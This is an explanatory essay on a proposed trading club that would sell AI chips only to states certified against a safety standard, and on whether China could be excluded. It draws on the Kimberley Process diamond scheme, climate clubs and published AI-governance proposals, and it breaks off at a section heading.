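# Excluding a major power such as China from a trading club for certified AI chips

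## How a trading club for certified AI chips would work

A trading club for certified AI chips is a proposed arrangement in which member states would sell AI chips to one another and refuse to sell them to any state not certified as meeting an agreed safety standard. AI chips are processors built to train or run large AI models. A state that cannot buy them has less computing power, or compute, for that work, and the hope is that governments would accept the standard rather than go without. The Kimberley Process, in force since 2003, is a precedent from the diamond trade, and lets its participants trade rough diamonds only with other participants.

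Unlike diamonds, chips are manufactured, so a rich enough state can try to make its own. Members of the club would sell chips only to certified states. Whether this could shut out a country able to make its own chips, in practice China, depends largely on the country's replacement share, which is the fraction of the access lost through exclusion that it can make up from other sources. Suppose an excluded state loses access to 100,000 chips a year, but makes 20,000 equally good ones and smuggles in 10,000. Its replacement share is 30%, and the club has deprived it of 70,000 chips a year.

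### Why AI chips are a candidate

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than algorithms or finished models, which anyone with a hard drive can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for governing AI through compute: outsiders can detect it, because training a large model takes buildings that use a lot of power; suppliers can withhold it from a buyer; and regulators can measure it by counting arithmetic operations. A trading club relies most on suppliers' ability to withhold chips, which does little unless there are few suppliers. AI chips have very few, as the path of a single chip shows.

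### One chip from design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the Blackwell, one of the leading AI chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest. China's Huawei, which manufactures through a separate supply chain because of US export controls, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

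To turn the design into silicon, a factory needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. In October 2026 ASML reported record sales of €11.7 billion and warned that it could not keep up with demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

The factory belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though its first plant in Arizona now makes four-nanometre chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at 72.5%, with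 Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. That figure includes every kind of chip, even cheap ones for televisions, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chip production. At this stage TSMC makes the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which stacks memory dies so that data can move quickly. Three firms make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung, also of South Korea, took 33%, and Micron of the United States took 18%, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures that Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. HBM has also become the most expensive component, making up about two-thirds of the four big American designers' component spending by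 the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

The memory stacks then go to TSMC, which places them next to the logic die on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and nearly every major AI chip uses it. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment.

Our Blackwell most likely ends up in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone there and about 10% has gone to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

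The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have jurisdiction over nearly every step of the supply chain, so a club could start with those four without waiting for a global treaty. Inspectors could count AI chips more easily by monitoring memory and packaging than by monitoring logic fabrication, where they would have to separate AI chips from many others. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, because the same logic factories also make chips for phones and PCs.

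Scarcity helps the sellers too. A firm that turns a customer away normally loses the sale, but in 2026 another buyer is waiting for the chip. According to CNAS, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to a newer chip that American firms had already ordered. New factories take two to four years to build, so the shortage will not end quickly, but a glut would make exclusion more expensive for the members. The concentration may not last either, and Ansari thinks the period in which it makes this kind of governance workable is already shrinking.

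### The working parts

The members would first set a standard. It might require a state to declare its large data centres, admit inspectors and keep every training run below a set amount of compute. Agreeing on that limit would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat a compute limit as a substitute for a better rule, such as requiring international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe. They use the substitute because the field understands AI safety too poorly to say much about the better rule. A club could easily end up certifying compliance with limits that it can measure but that are only loosely related to what makes AI dangerous.

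Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would determine which states complied with its safeguards, and club members would use its findings to decide whom to trade with. An excluded government would want to know who appoints the agency's inspectors.

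The certifier would also need a registry that gave each chip an identity number when it left the factory and logged its owner and location at every later sale. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a system that follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that they compared include a registry of chip locations.

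Chips already in use would be harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the remainder to China, and the other roughly 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. The club's first inventory would therefore depend on what states chose to declare and on a search for undeclared chips. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

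Chips can also be moved after they are sold. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A registry entry would have looked valid until the chips were shipped. Inspectors can guard against this by visiting, counting the chips and leaving cameras behind, which requires access to the building but no new technology.

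The alternative is a check built into the chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a short message, a "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. With well-placed servers, a quick enough reply can prove that a chip is not in China. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may have been busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem.

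Once the members had a list of certified states and a registry, they would stop selling to everyone else. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, officials deny transfers outside it by default, both of chips and of the equipment that makes them. Equipment arguably deserves the stricter treatment, because a chip goes out of date in a few years, but a state could join the club, equip a factory, leave, and go on producing. Without a trade ban, the club would be only a monitoring scheme, yet only three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips, far fewer than include a registry. Just one restricts remote access, in which a customer rents chips in another country's data centre. If the club didn't restrict renting, a company in an excluded state could still train models on members' chips, although the members could at least monitor what it did with them.

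A member that broke the standard would lose its certificate and, with it, the right to buy more chips, but it would keep the chips it had. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it, so an expelled state would fall behind over several years. Offline licensing would speed this up, because the club could refuse to renew the licences that chips need to run. Under that design, CNAS explains, a chip uses up its licence as it computes, and then slows down or stops. No such system is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip metering these licences depend on would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

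The club would also need a way to readmit expelled states. Such a state might declare its chips again, let inspectors return, and regain its right to buy chips once the certifier was satisfied. If the members never published those terms, or kept changing them, the state would have little reason to comply.

### What the certificate covers

People use "certified compute" for AI chips, for the data centres that hold them and for whole states, and certification means something different in each case. Certifying a chip means confirming that it is in the registry, that it is where its owner says it is, and that its built-in controls work. Certifying a data centre covers the site and what runs there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, roughly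 two servers' worth, to be housed in monitored facilities. Certifying a state, as in Belfield's scheme, means judging whether its government complies, and the result determines whether anybody in the country can import advanced chips in quantity.

If certificates went to data centres, a Chinese company could run an inspected site and buy chips for it while the rest of the country remained shut out. If they went to states, one secret data centre could cut off the supply of chips to every university and hospital in the country. Certifying states would put far more pressure on the government, but it would also punish many people who had no part in the violation and give the government a stronger reason to build a chip industry outside the club's control.

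### Outcasting and export control

Outcasting means enforcing a rule by denying the violator the benefits of cooperation, without using force. A club outcasts a state if it stops selling chips to that state for breaching the standard and resumes sales when the state complies.

An export control is a national rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain buyers, or requires a licence to send them. States can coordinate their controls. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, the members agree on a common list, and each country's own agency grants or refuses the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) takes this arrangement as a model for AI chips. States that coordinate their controls against a named rival form an export-control bloc.

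Customs officers stop a shipment of chips the same way in either case, but the two cases differ in whether the buyer's government can do anything to get later shipments through.

No trading club for certified AI chips exists as of December 2026. In April, Ansari wrote that international proposals of this kind were at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and since December 2025 it has led Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Neither the restrictions nor the coalition offers chips in return for meeting a common safety standard.

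People fall into three camps on whether to build such a club and whether to exclude China from it. The first argues that exclusion enforces a standard, because a state that wants chips will accept the conditions for buying them. The second supports excluding China even if it would accept those conditions, because exclusion preserves the lead that the United States and its allies have over it. The third argues that excluding China defeats the purpose, because the standard would then bind everyone except the members' main rival in AI.

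## Why exclusion worked in the diamond trade

The diamond trade offers a working example for people who think exclusion can enforce a safety standard for AI chips. During the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries partly funded their wars with rough (unpolished) diamonds. United Nations sanctions failed to keep those stones out of legitimate trade, so governments, diamond companies and campaign groups negotiated the Kimberley Process.

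### The trade rule and its coverage

A government that joins the scheme must attach a certificate to every shipment of rough diamonds bound for another participant and demand one for every shipment that arrives. The certificate attests that the shipment contains no conflict diamonds, which the scheme defines as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The government must also ban all trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. No treaty imposes these duties, and each participant passes its own law. The EU's law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), requires officials to detain any parcel that arrives without a valid certificate or in a container with a broken seal.

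The ban on outside trade makes Kimberley a trading club. If the scheme only issued certificates, a producer that disliked the rules could ignore them and sell to whichever country was least careful. Under the ban, that producer has to find a buyer outside the club, and hardly any exist. In December 2026 the Kimberley Process had 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU counted as one participant (IANS, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026). They account for about 99.8% of the world's rough diamond production (GS Times, *India Assumes Chair of Kimberley Process for 2026*).

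Mines produced $9.23 billion of rough diamonds in 2025, according to the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026). Russia, Botswana and Angola accounted for 71% of that value, and Canada and Namibia for another 17%. All five participate in the Kimberley Process, and so do the main buyers. India took 43% of rough imports by value, the United Arab Emirates 28%, the EU 14% and China 5%. These shares cover only trade that participants report, so they would leave out a deal between two outsiders.

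For a country facing exclusion, the buyers matter most. India mined no rough diamonds in 2025 but imported $11.07 billion of them, and its share of world imports rose from just under 40% the year before, according to *Russia Still Leads in Rough Diamond Output, But Botswana’s Value Jumps 45%* by GJEPC, the Indian gem trade's export council. A producer that leaves the club loses India, the Emirates and the EU at once, which together make up 85% of the recorded market. The other 15% also consists of participants.

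### The Republic of Congo's removal and return

The Republic of Congo (Brazzaville) mines few diamonds, while the much larger Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), across the river, mines a great many. The smaller Congo was able to join the Kimberley Process in 2003 because it had passed the required regulations. Nobody had checked whether it enforced them, since the criteria for joining covered only the rules on paper, as the campaign group Global Witness pointed out in 2004.

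It soon became obvious that Congo's government was certifying other countries' stones. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put Congo's production at about 50,000 carats a year and its exports between four and five million. The Kimberley Process can send a review mission when there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only if the country agrees. Congo agreed, and a South African-led team of government, industry and campaign-group experts visited from 31 May to 4 June 2004.

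The team compared the country's exports with what its mines could plausibly produce. Balint-Kurti (2004) reported in *Congo Suspended From World*, an Associated Press article on the confidential findings, that exports were about 100 times estimated production and that smugglers had brought in virtually all of the 5.2 million carats Congo put on the market each year. The stones went out through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, avoiding the stricter checks at Antwerp, the centre of the trade. In Switzerland, Congolese officials declared gem-quality stones at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the market average was $75.90. Swiss officials noticed the low values but thought they had no power to refuse diamonds with correct certificates, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Report blames DRC for diamond smuggling* (2004), whose headline mistakenly names the DRC instead of the Republic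 of Congo.

The government told the investigators that all the stones were mined in the country. But within days of their visit, its mining minister told reporters that smugglers were bringing diamonds in and that the country could not control its borders (Robinson 2004, *Congo Confirms Cannot Stop Illegal Diamond Trafficking*).

On 9 July 2004 the Kimberley chair, Tim Martin of Canada, removed the Republic of Congo from the scheme by circulating a new list of participants that left it out. The European Commission then deleted the country from the list in EU law, which obliged officials in Antwerp to turn its diamonds away. Balint-Kurti reported that the scheme's 45 signatory countries then accounted for 98% of the world diamond trade, and that one of them, the United States, bought two-thirds of the world's diamonds. Congo called the decision arbitrary and accused other members, particularly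 the DRC, of conspiring against it. Britain supported the expulsion, but a minister told Parliament that the government would consider any request for technical help with rejoining, according to Hansard (2004).

Congo took more than three years to get back in. In *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville’s Best Friend* (Deibert, 2007), Stephane Chardon, who led the working group on readmission, said that Congo needed a law controlling imports and exports, controls on who could issue certificates, and a way to trace each stone from the mine to the point of export. In 2007 international experts visited again and found significant progress. Karel Kovanda, then the Kimberley chair, told Reuters that only administrative matters remained. The members readmitted Congo that November, at a meeting in Brussels.

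Most of the evidence that the reforms were real comes from Kimberley officials and the Congolese government, who both had reasons to call them a success. Annie Dunnebacke, a campaigner at Global Witness, was more guarded, saying that Congo had come a long way but that borders in the region were still porous and controls often weak (Hennessy, *Congo's Diamond Industry Let Back Into Kimberly Process*).

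### The Lebanese outlet

Congo found at least one buyer during its exclusion. Lebanon imported US$90 million of rough diamonds from Congo in February 2005 and $66 million in March, according to Lebanese customs data that Global Witness (2005) published. The trade was legal because Lebanon was also outside the Kimberley Process, whose rules bind only participants. The Kimberley Process had admitted Lebanon by mistake, before the country had passed the necessary law, and suspended it in the spring of 2004. Congo also shipped Lebanon $15 million of diamonds in May 2004, which the rules prohibited because Congo was still a participant.

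The $156 million figure may be too high. A Lebanese official confirmed to Global Witness that the diamonds came from Congo but said that someone had inflated their value. The suspiciously round sums fit that explanation, and so does Congo's earlier trade. Sun Journal, covering the review mission's report, reported that the country declared $53.8 million of exports from April 2003 to May 2004. Two months of sales to Lebanon would have been worth almost three times what Congo had declared to the whole world in those 14 months. But Congo had been undervaluing its exports, so the true gap was probably smaller.

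Global Witness urged the Kimberley Process to keep Lebanon out until it had declared its stock of rough diamonds and explained the imports. Less than eight weeks later, on 20 September 2005, Lebanon became a participant again (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1574/2005*, 2005). As a member, Lebanon had to stop buying from Congo, so Congo lost this outlet more than two years before Congo itself was readmitted.

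Lebanon's trade raised new doubts after it joined the club. Its imports of rough diamonds rose from 186,365 carats in 2006 to 1.7 million in 2007 and 2.4 million in 2008, and people involved believed that most of the extra stones came from the Marange fields in Zimbabwe, according to IDEX Online. Admitting Lebanon had closed a gap in the club's coverage, but it also added a member whose trade needed monitoring.

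### Did exclusion cause the reforms?

The order of events fits the idea of outcasting, since Congo broke the rules, lost its market, changed its controls and then got the market back. Its communication minister, Alain Akouala, welcomed readmission because the country could again export diamonds worldwide, which suggests that Congo changed its controls at least partly to regain the market.

But other things changed in the same years. The war in the DRC ended in 2003, and the Congolese government signed a peace agreement with its own rebels that March. Peace may have made the borders easier to police even if Kimberley had not acted. Foreign governments were also willing to help with the reforms. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the expulsion, because there is only one country to study and no way to know how those three years would have gone without it.

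Congo stood to regain little by complying honestly. It could export only what the country mined, about 50,000 carats a year, worth roughly $3.8 million at the market average of $75.90 a carat. In return, it had to give up a trade in millions of smuggled carats. But exclusion had already cut the government off from most buyers for the smuggled stones, so by 2007 reform no longer meant giving up much.

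Other countries' cases are mixed. The Central African Republic overhauled its controls after a review mission in 2003, without being expelled, according to IMPACT (2005), a Canadian research group. In 2007 Venezuela submitted an important report while under threat of expulsion. But in 2013 the Kimberley Process embargoed the Central African Republic's diamond exports, after a coup and reports that rebels were living off diamonds. The embargo lasted more than a decade, though members partly eased it between 2015 and 2019. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* attributes part of the delay in lifting it to geopolitical tension after Russia's Wagner mercenaries arrived. A government that does not control its mines may also be unable to comply, even if it badly wants to regain access to the market.

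### A condition for taking part

Exclusion can change a government's mind only if a simple inequality holds. Let A be the value of access to the club's trade, in dollars a year. Let K be the yearly cost of complying with the standard, including any income or advantage the state gives up. Let r be the state's replacement share.

A state that complies gets A and pays K, which leaves it with A − K. A state that stays out pays nothing and keeps rA. Complying is the better choice when A − K is greater than rA, or

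A × (1 − r) > K.

The left-hand side is the net loss from exclusion. The following numbers are invented and describe no real country.

| Invented state | A | r | A × (1 − r) | K | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small producer | $100 million | 10% | $90 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Large power with its own supply | $100 billion | 70% | $30 billion | $40 billion | No |

Exclusion costs the large power more than 300 times as much as it costs the small producer, but the large power still refuses to join. The club could change this by blocking other sources of supply. If the replacement share r fell to 50%, exclusion would cost the large power $50 billion a year, and it would join. The club could also set a less demanding standard. At a replacement share of 70%, the large power would accept any standard that cost it less than $30 billion. Whether China resembles this large power depends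 on how many chips it can make, smuggle or rent.

Lebanon raised Congo's replacement share, r. If the customs figures were accurate, Congo may have replaced everything it had lost, in which case r was at least 1 and the government had no commercial reason to reform. The share fell when Lebanon rejoined.

The inequality assumes that a state that complies is certain to be admitted. If the state must pay K first and believes its chance of admission is only p, the condition becomes p × A × (1 − r) > K. At p = 20%, the small producer's expected gain is $18 million, less than the $20 million cost, so it stays out. In the diamond trade p was high, because the scheme is open to any applicant "willing and able" to meet its requirements, and both Lebanon and Congo got back in. If a club excluded a state because of its identity, regardless of its conduct, p would be zero and the state would have no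 reason to comply.

The replacement share can also change over time. Congo had few diamonds in the ground, so it could not raise its replacement share by investing. A state shut out of a chip club could do so by building factories.

### Russia, a major power inside the scheme

Congo was easy to remove because the other members hardly needed it. Russia would be much harder to remove. It was the largest producer of rough diamonds by value in 2025, for the third year running, according to Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year*, and its main mining company, Alrosa, is partly state-owned. The participants also decide by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the scheme's rules provide only for the chair to hold consultations.

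After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States proposed that members discuss whether diamonds were helping to pay for the war at a meeting in Botswana that June. They also proposed discussing a wider definition of conflict diamonds that would cover governments as well as rebels. A draft agenda set aside an hour for the discussion, but the item was dropped before the meeting began, according to Cyprus Mail's *Top producer Russia thwarts move to redefine conflict diamonds* (2022). Russia had objected, with the support of Belarus, Mali, the Central African Republic and Kyrgyzstan, according to Mining Weekly's *Civil society group flays diamond watchdog over Russia stalemate*.

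The same group tried again at the annual plenary in November. The United States asked whether Russia should keep chairing two of the scheme's working groups, and Ukraine argued that it was immoral to let Russia and Belarus remain members. Six governments, including Russia's, wrote to oppose any discussion. The plenary did not take up the subject, and its closing communiqué noted "divergent opinions" on whether it fell within the scheme's mandate, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda*.

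At the 2023 Kimberley Process plenary, Russia would not agree to a communiqué acknowledging that Ukraine had made a request, according to a US statement in allAfrica's *United States Participation in Kimberley Process Plenary Meetings*. Delegates argued until four in the morning and went home without a communiqué, JCK reported. After a third plenary failed to address the subject in 2024, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) noted in its *Statement by the Spokesperson on regrettable developments during the Plenary meeting* (2024) that the EU had banned Russian diamonds in coordination with the G7, outside the Kimberley Process.

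The deadlock continued at the New Delhi plenary, which ended on 4 December 2026. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that members again failed to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. It also reports that, according to the scheme's coalition of campaign groups, members could not agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia. Russia may not be the only obstacle, since the coalition said vetoes on the definition came from all sides at the 2025 plenary. The New Delhi meeting did adopt four administrative decisions, IANS reported. One makes Armenia, which in 2022 wrote to oppose discussing Russia, the chair for 2028.

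Russia can reasonably argue that the scheme doesn't apply to it, because the scheme covers diamonds that finance rebels and the Russian government is not a rebel movement. Edward Asscher, then president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, opposed neither side but told the 2022 plenary that a war between two sovereign states was clearly outside the mandate. Congo had broken a rule it had already accepted, whereas Russia's critics wanted to change the rule. The dispute therefore suggests that a major power with a few allies can stop the members from updating the standard, but it is poor evidence on whether the Kimberley Process would expel a major power for plain cheating. The ability to block updates would be a serious weakness in a chip club, because an AI safety standard would need frequent revision.

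Removing Russia would also have hurt the other members far more than removing Congo did. They would have lost almost 30% of the world's new rough diamonds by value, and India's importers would have had to find other suppliers. Removal probably would not have changed Russia's conduct. Russia exported $2.54 billion of rough diamonds in 2025, and even if it had replaced none of those sales, the loss could hardly have outweighed whatever its government thought it would gain from the war.

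A chip club could decide by majority vote, so that no single member could block a change. But a major power might then prefer to stay out, because the other members could outvote it on the standard or vote to expel it.

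## The case that exclusion enforces a safety standard

People who see a chip club as a way to enforce a safety standard would be willing to sell chips to China if it met the standard. Members would refuse to sell to a state only because of what it did, let any state qualify, and resume sales once an excluded state complied. If the Chinese government declared its large data centres, admitted inspectors and kept training runs below the agreed limit, Chinese companies could buy chips on the same terms as German ones. The American government would lose its certificate if it broke the rules.

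The threat of exclusion would give every government a reason to comply with the safety standard, without anyone having to threaten force. The strength of that reason depends on what an excluded state can do instead. The theory, the precedents and the AI proposals behind this view rest on different assumptions about those alternatives.

### Enforcement without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that a legal system can enforce its rules without police by denying offenders the benefits of cooperation, as medieval Iceland did with outlaws. It can also rely on outsiders to deny those benefits. This is their answer to sceptics who say that international law is not real law because no world police force can make a government obey it. For example, members of the Universal Postal Union may stop carrying mail to and from a country that refuses to carry theirs.

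The post office's method of answering an offence in kind would not work for AI. If one state trains a dangerous model, the others do not become safer by training another. Human rights treaties have the same problem, since states cannot sensibly answer torture with torture. European governments instead threaten to expel a serious offender from the Council of Europe, which would exclude it from a wide range of economic and political programmes. Hathaway and Shapiro call this a cross-countermeasure. Members of a chip club would likewise respond to unsafe AI by withholding chips.

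Refusing to trade also costs the states that refuse, so some will avoid it if they can. The UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963 and took 14 years to make it mandatory. In 1992 it ordered every UN member to impose sanctions on Libya, which eventually surrendered the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Hathaway and Shapiro think mandatory sanctions work better on the whole, although they need wider political agreement first.

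Other governments may be too eager to exclude a country. An industry that wants protection from foreign competitors will welcome an alleged violation as an excuse for a trade barrier. The usual safeguard is to have a disinterested body decide whether the violation happened. A chip club would badly need such a body, because officials who already wanted to hold China back would have a motive to find violations.

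A safety standard is in one respect easier to enforce by withholding chips than by detaining ships. A chip seller only has to keep the chips, while a port may need force to stop an unsafe tanker whose crew ignores an order not to sail. Customs officers would still have to catch chip smugglers.

Outcasting works only on a state that has something to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma, which by 2011 was so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. China is in a somewhat similar position with advanced chips, because the United States has restricted sales since 2022. A club would therefore have little left to threaten China with, and would work mainly by offering to restore access in return for compliance.

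### How large the penalty has to be

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines a shared standard with a trading club. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, even those that keep making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that deplete it. The treaty therefore gives its parties an exclusive benefit. As Hathaway and Shapiro explain, parties may trade the listed chemicals with one another but must ban imports from non-parties and exports to them. A party that exceeds its limits can also lose its trading rights, although the other parties first try to bring it back into compliance through talks.

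Countries that needed to import CFCs or hoped to export them stood to lose trade by staying out of the Montreal Protocol. A country with its own CFC factories and a large home market would have lost much less, because it could keep supplying itself. All countries also had a direct interest in saving the ozone layer, so we cannot tell from the treaty's membership how much the trade ban led countries to join.

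In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tried to work out how large a trade penalty a climate treaty would need. He began with why countries cut emissions too little on their own. Let γ be the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and let θ be a country's share of world output. If damage is proportional to output, the country itself suffers only θγ. It will cut emissions until cutting another ton costs θγ, although the world would gain from further cuts until the cost reached γ. If the damage were $50 a ton, to pick a number for illustration, a country with a tenth of world output would stop when cutting another ton cost $5.

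The average voluntary carbon price across all countries, weighted by output, is γ × Σθ². For the world's economies, Σθ² is about 0.12, so countries acting alone would price carbon at about 12% of the efficient level on average. Unsafe AI would create the same problem if most of the harm from an accident fell on other countries.

Treaties without penalties do little better in the model. When two countries cooperate, each considers the damage its emissions do to the other and cuts them further. But every new member raises the carbon price that all members must charge, which makes it more tempting to leave and benefit from the others' cuts. If all countries are identical, no agreement among more than three of them is stable.

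In Nordhaus's club, each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above a target, such as $25 a ton, using any policy it likes. Members also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus found that a relatively low tariff would bring high participation as long as the target was no more than $50 a ton. Peterson's *Climate Club* gives that tariff as 4%.

A stricter club may need a larger penalty than that figure suggests. Bourany (2024) models climate agreements with a 50% tariff on goods from non-members, in a world where the ideal carbon tax would be $130 a ton. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, but a more demanding target also makes joining more expensive, so a club needs a heavier penalty to keep its members.

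Nordhaus's tariff falls on everything an outsider sells to the club. The outsider can avoid it only by selling at home or to other outsiders, which gets harder as the club grows. A chip club withholds only one product, which a rich enough state can learn to make. Nordhaus also assumes that governments maximise national economic welfare, but a government that expects AI to decide its military standing may accept economic losses that no government in his model would.

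### Restricting trade in both directions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club that would restrict imports as well as chip exports. An International AI Organization would certify states whose laws met an agreed standard and whose regulators could enforce it. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to sell that state chips.

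Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground their planes. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to reach those markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

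In one version of the AI standard, a state would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ arithmetic operations as an example of a large run. Data-centre operators would account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. Each state's own regulator would inspect its companies, so the most advanced labs would not have to reveal their methods to foreign inspectors. A small state could ask the international organisation to monitor on its behalf.

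The scheme covers only civilian AI. A major power could therefore join without opening its military projects to anyone, which makes joining easier. It could also move a dangerous project under military control and escape the rules.

The import restrictions matter most for a state like China. If China could make all the chips it needed, an export ban would do it little harm, but it could still lose foreign customers for its AI services, or for a car whose driving software a Chinese lab had trained. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can count chips, but they can't easily tell which model helped design a product, and people can copy an openly released model without importing anything.

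Members might also fail to enforce the rules, since each would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. If South Korea, say, sold memory chips to an uncertified state, it would risk losing its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. A member that wanted to stop enforcing would have to persuade the others to change the rules. This method has worked in parts of shipping regulation.

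The same condition could also bring the club down. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's exit could set off a cascade of departures that would reduce the agreement to a weaker, voluntary one or end it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members make up 80% of the world market for AI products and that one member with 40% leaves. The remaining members then have access to 40% of the market instead of 80%, and must restrict trade with 60% instead of 20%. This gives each of them much more reason to leave. The United States is the most obvious state whose departure could start such a cascade.

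Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls, as evidence that certifying states can work. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which suggests that governments will change their laws to stay off a list. It is much harder to measure whether money laundering has fallen, and an AI club could have the same trouble telling whether a country with good paperwork also has safe AI.

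An open standard may also be easier to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let countries restrict trade to protect life or health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. A WTO panel would ask how much a restriction contributed to safety and whether a milder measure would do. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on an agreed international standard would probably pass if they reduced the risks. The advantage over an ordinary export control may be small, though, because the same treaties contain a broad exception for national security.

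### Rewards for joining

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology, proposes a club with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Most states willing to accept the terms could join. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from acquiring dangerous ones. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

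These terms closely match the participation condition from the diamond trade, under which a state complies if p × A × (1 − r) > K. Open membership raises p, the chance that a complying state is admitted. Sharing benefits raises A, the value of access. Export controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing lower r, the share of that access an outsider can replace. K is the burden of complying, which comes mainly from regulation, and O'Keefe tries to keep it low by limiting the standards to catastrophic risks. The agreement would not cover a model with no dangerous capabilities, so each state could treat it as it liked.

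The benefits might include cheap access to leading models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient states to have the main say in what they receive. A state could collect its share and then break the agreement. Members can cut off access to a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot easily recover chips they have shipped or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) they have handed over.

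O'Keefe adds that the club may have to compete with Chinese technology aid that comes with fewer conditions. If China had chips to spare, a state that the club expelled could buy them, much as the Republic of Congo sold its diamonds to Lebanon. Excluding China could therefore weaken the club's hold over every other state.

### Building on existing export controls

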